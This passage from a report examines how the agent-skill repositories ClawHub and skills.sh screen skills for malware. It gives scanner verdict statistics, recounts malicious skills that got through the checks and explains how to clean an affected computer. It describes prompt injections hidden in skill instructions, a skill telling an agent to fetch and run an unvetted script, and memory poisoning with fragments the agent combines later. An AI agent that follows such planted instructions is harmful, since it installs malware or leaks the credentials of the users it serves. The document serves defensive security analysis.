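OpenClaw called the scan "not a silver bullet" and told users that a clean result doesn't mean a skill is safe. A skill that uses ordinary language to direct an agent to do harm won't trigger a virus signature, and a carefully written prompt injection won't be in a database of known threats. Code Insight reads a skill's instructions and had already recognised the "Yahoo Finance" skill as dangerous, so The Decoder's claim that the software can't catch prompt injections at all is too strong. The software can catch some, but users can't rely on it to catch a well-disguised one.

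### ClawScan and the NVIDIA partnership

ClawHub soon added its own reviewer, ClawScan, which reads a skill's files but does not run them. A ClawScan verdict on ClawHub (2026) shows that by 8 March the system was using a small OpenAI model to judge whether each skill's contents matched its stated purpose.

On 1 June, OpenClaw announced a larger version in partnership with the chip company NVIDIA. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub now checks every new version of a skill before publication. ClawScan receives the results of three scanners: VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risks such as hidden instructions and unnecessary access. It also uses the skill's origin and the publisher's moderation history, then gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub publishes the findings in a Skill Card, along with the skill's origin and what it can do. The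 card is based on ClawHub's checks rather than the publisher's description.

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, published the verdicts on 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
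| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

The scanners look for different things and rarely agree. Only 468 skills were flagged by all three. SkillSpector alone flagged almost half of the collection, partly because it warns about what a skill could do as well as signs of malice. For example, it gave its highest risk score to a skill that handles sensitive health data. ClawScan rated the same skill clean because it handles the data openly.

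ClawScan reached 50 of its 206 malicious verdicts without a warning from any scanner, using each skill's origin, listing details and moderation record. This suggests a publisher's history is worth checking even when the files look harmless.

ClawScan classed more than a third of all skills as suspicious, which is worrying because users who see a warning that often will probably learn to ignore it. One of the skills it flagged, a controller for Roku televisions, came from a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill seemed genuine, but it could also receive commands through Telegram, which its description did not make clear. Another worry is that ClawScan overrode VirusTotal's warnings on 1,847 skills and classed them as clean. Nearly all of those verdicts may be correct, since antivirus engines raise false alarms too, but no one outside the project has checked them.

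Koc and colleagues all work for OpenClaw or NVIDIA, and a language model produced the verdicts. They say that the verdicts are not established facts and that the figures don't measure how common malicious skills are.

### Outside audits on skills.sh

skills.sh relies on other companies. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* names three auditors, Gen, Socket and Snyk, and puts the number of skills covered at over 60,000. Each company's result appears on the skill's page. Since version 1.4.0, Vercel's installation program also shows the results before it adds a skill.

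| | ClawHub, February | ClawHub, June | skills.sh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the skill | VirusTotal | ClawScan, with three scanners' results | Three companies, separately |
| When | After publication | Before publication, according to OpenClaw | After the skill joins the list |
| Suspicious skill | Available with a warning | Labelled as needing caution | Risk level shown |
| Malicious skill | Download blocked | Release blocked | Hidden from search and the leaderboard |

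The most important difference is in the last row. Someone with a direct link to a malicious skill on skills.sh can still open its page, where a warning appears before installation. Vercel can hide a listing, but the files stay on GitHub until their owner or GitHub removes them. Skills.sh lists a skill only once somebody installs it, so the first person to install it may have no audit to read.

Separate verdicts let users see when the auditors disagree, but leave them to decide whom to believe. On skills.sh (2026), Snyk failed a skill called product-changelog on 19 February and rated its risk critical because it contained an instruction to download an installation script from an unvetted website and run it immediately. Malware often arrives this way, as do programs from many honest companies. A user who saw the warning would still need to find out who ran the website.

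### Did the checks keep malicious skills out?

Liu and colleagues reported their 157 confirmed malicious skills to the operators of SkillsMP and skills.rest, and all 157 were eventually removed. This is the repositories' best result. It shows that the operators acted on a detailed report from researchers, but not that they could find malicious skills themselves.

Around March, Wang and colleagues used their MalSkills detector to find 262 malicious skills on ClawHub, Skills Directory and skills.sh that nobody had publicly reported. All three repositories already had security checks, which had evidently missed these skills or failed to stop people from finding them.

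The 262 make up about 0.26% of the skills that the researchers collected from the three repositories, compared with 0.22% on the other four repositories in the study. Attackers had concentrated on ClawHub from the start, so these rates don't show that checks make no difference. The figures also cover only the malicious skills that got through. Judging how well the checks worked would require knowing how many they stopped, but neither ClawHub nor skills.sh has published a count of malicious skills blocked before anyone could install them.

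Unit 42's findings are more damaging. The two TradingView skills reused the original campaign's false prerequisite and still got through, three months after ClawHub began scanning. Unit 42 also found a clean VirusTotal verdict on omnicogg's page about two months after JFrog had exposed the skill. OpenClaw acted on Unit 42's report, but a repository that misses known tricks leaves much of its detection to outside researchers.

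ClawHub's June system may do better than the one Unit 42 examined. No comparable outside study has tested it.

### Copies that outlived the listing

OpenSourceMalware told the OpenClaw team several times that deleted skills were still in OpenClaw's public GitHub archive, but the skills were still there when OpenSourceMalware published its report in February.

It is unclear whether OpenClaw later removed the malicious files from the archive. Deleting them from the current version would help new users, but they would remain in the project's Git history and in existing copies. Researchers need such samples to test scanners, but an archive that people use as a source of working skills is a bad place to keep them.

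### Cleaning a computer that installed the skill

Installing a skill copies its folder to the computer running the agent. A repository can delete the listing and block new downloads, but users have to delete the copies they already installed. Deleting the folder doesn't undo anything a malicious skill has already done, such as installing a program, changing other files or sending passwords to an attacker.

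| What may remain | Why deleting the skill doesn't fix it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | It is a separate program | Disconnect the computer and scan it, or reinstall the system |
| Changes to SOUL.md, AGENTS.md or MEMORY.md | These files are outside the skill's folder | Restore a copy from before the installation, or rewrite them |
| Scheduled tasks and hooks | The computer or the agent starts them automatically | Remove any that the skill added |
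| An attacker's login key | The computer still accepts it | Remove unknown keys from the list |
| Stolen credentials | The attacker has a copy | Replace all of them from a clean device |

Unit 42 found that some of the fake auto-updaters on ClawHub registered a scheduled task that kept contacting the attacker's server after the user removed the skill. A user who deleted only the skill might not realize that the attacker could still send commands to the computer.

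Checking persistent instruction files takes more than a quick look for strange commands. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, quoted by The Hacker News, warn that an attacker could store harmless-looking fragments in an agent's memory and have the agent combine them later. Restoring an old copy is safer than reviewing the files line by line, but the agent will lose whatever it has learned since that copy was made.

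For the first ClawHavoc skills, OpenSourceMalware suggested searching the Mac's command history for the attacker's address and looking for the malware among running programs and temporary files. A match is strong evidence of infection, but these checks can miss infected Macs because the history may not include commands the agent ran and the attacker can change the address. SOC Prime, another security company, also recommends checking whether the agent's stored settings have changed.

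The user should replace credentials after removing the malware, or from a different device, because an infostealer still on the device can collect the new passwords too. The Atomic Stealer variant that Trend Micro studied took Telegram chats and VPN profiles as well as the Mac's stored passwords. Stolen browser data can include active logins, so the user should also sign out of every session. A cryptocurrency wallet's private key can't be changed, so the user has to move the money to a new wallet.

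The user also has to replace keys that the malicious skill had no obvious reason to use, because on an unrestricted installation it could read whatever the agent could. It is hard to prove that an infostealer did not run, and a missed key can remain useful to the attacker for months. Replacing everything takes hours and may interrupt other services, so someone who isn't sure the payload ran will be tempted to skip it.

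### Should repositories review skills before publishing them?

The main argument for open publishing is that there are too many skills for people to review. OpenClaw says ClawScan handles thousands of new publications a day. If 2,000 arrived in a day and each took ten minutes to review, ClawHub would need about 42 people working eight-hour days. OpenClaw is a free project, and most publishers have only one skill. Many of them would give up if they had to wait weeks for approval, and users would lose useful skills along with the harmful ones.

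Prior review also protects users less than it seems to. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. It found that vetting was weak and that some developers changed how their skills worked after approval. AIR's brand-landingpage passed the review for a popular GitHub collection in much the same way.

The argument for reviewing skills before publication is that users otherwise find the malware first. A reviewer with some experience could have rejected many of the early ClawHavoc skills in minutes. One account could not have published hundreds of near-identical skills if someone had needed to approve the first few. Review would also make it harder for attackers to try again, as the one behind the imitation ClawHub tool did on the day ClawHub removed it.

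Holding a new skill until automated checks finish seems clearly worthwhile. It briefly delays honest publishers and closes the gap that ClawHub's February system left open. Human review of every skill is unrealistic, but people could review the most-installed ones. Only 755 of the skills on skills.sh that *Context Matters* examined had more than 1,000 installs. At an hour each, one full-time reviewer could check them all in less than five months. However, the reviewer would have to recheck skills after each update, and a malicious skill could still reach up to 1,000 installs before a person reviewed it.

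Koc and colleagues also favour human judgement for disputed skills, because intent and disclosure are often hard to assess automatically. They consider test runs in a sandbox the most accurate evidence of what a skill does, but too expensive to use across a whole repository.

### ClawHub and skills.sh in late 2026

Both repositories are still open to nearly anyone. ClawHub's published rules from the summer combine automated checks with user reports, account bans and an appeal process. According to an August guide on Tessl, ClawHub staff can permanently delete a skill, or overrule the scanners and restore one. If ClawHub blocks a skill, its publisher can download the scan results, correct the skill and submit a new version. This is fair to honest publishers, but it also lets attackers see what the scanners detected.

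ClawHub has also tightened its rules on names. In June, the security company Manifold found 23 skills whose names made them look like official OpenClaw or ClawHub releases. *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news brief from DoNews, reports that there was no evidence of malicious code in the skills and that ClawHub removed them all within two days. OpenClaw's moderation rules now include a process for companies to claim their names.

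It is unclear whether ClawHub withholds every new skill until its checks finish, because the July publishing guide is less definite about this than the June announcement.

skills.sh has added auditors without changing its basic design. By June its audit results could also come from two more companies, Runlayer and ZeroLeaks, according to SkillSafe, which sells a competing service. In July the Paperclip copies still spread through the site for three weeks before Zenity reported them.

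OpenClaw and NVIDIA have proposed, as a next step, that ClawHub digitally sign each skill after checking it. ClawHub had not introduced this when Koc and colleagues wrote their paper. A signature would let users confirm that nobody had altered the files since the check, including in copies downloaded from elsewhere, but it would not make the check more accurate.
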